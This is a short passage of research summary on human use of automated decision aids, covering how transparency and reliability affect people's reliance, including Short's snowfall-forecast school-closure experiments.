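Short summaries can also omit the distinction. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's online summary of the 2025 experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues states that greater transparency improves how accurately people use automation. It does not mention refusals or the stronger tendency to agree, although the full article discusses both.

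Besides affecting how much each kind of decision counts, the agent's reliability may change how people use the information. Short compares four earlier experiments that varied both reliability and transparency. The effect of transparency depended on reliability in two of them, including the one by Gegoff and colleagues, but not in the other two. Short then ran two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, in which people used a snowfall forecast to decide whether to close a school. The forecasts were 70% or 90% reliable, and some came with the raw data. The results suggested that the data helped more when the forecast was less reliable, but this was only a trend.
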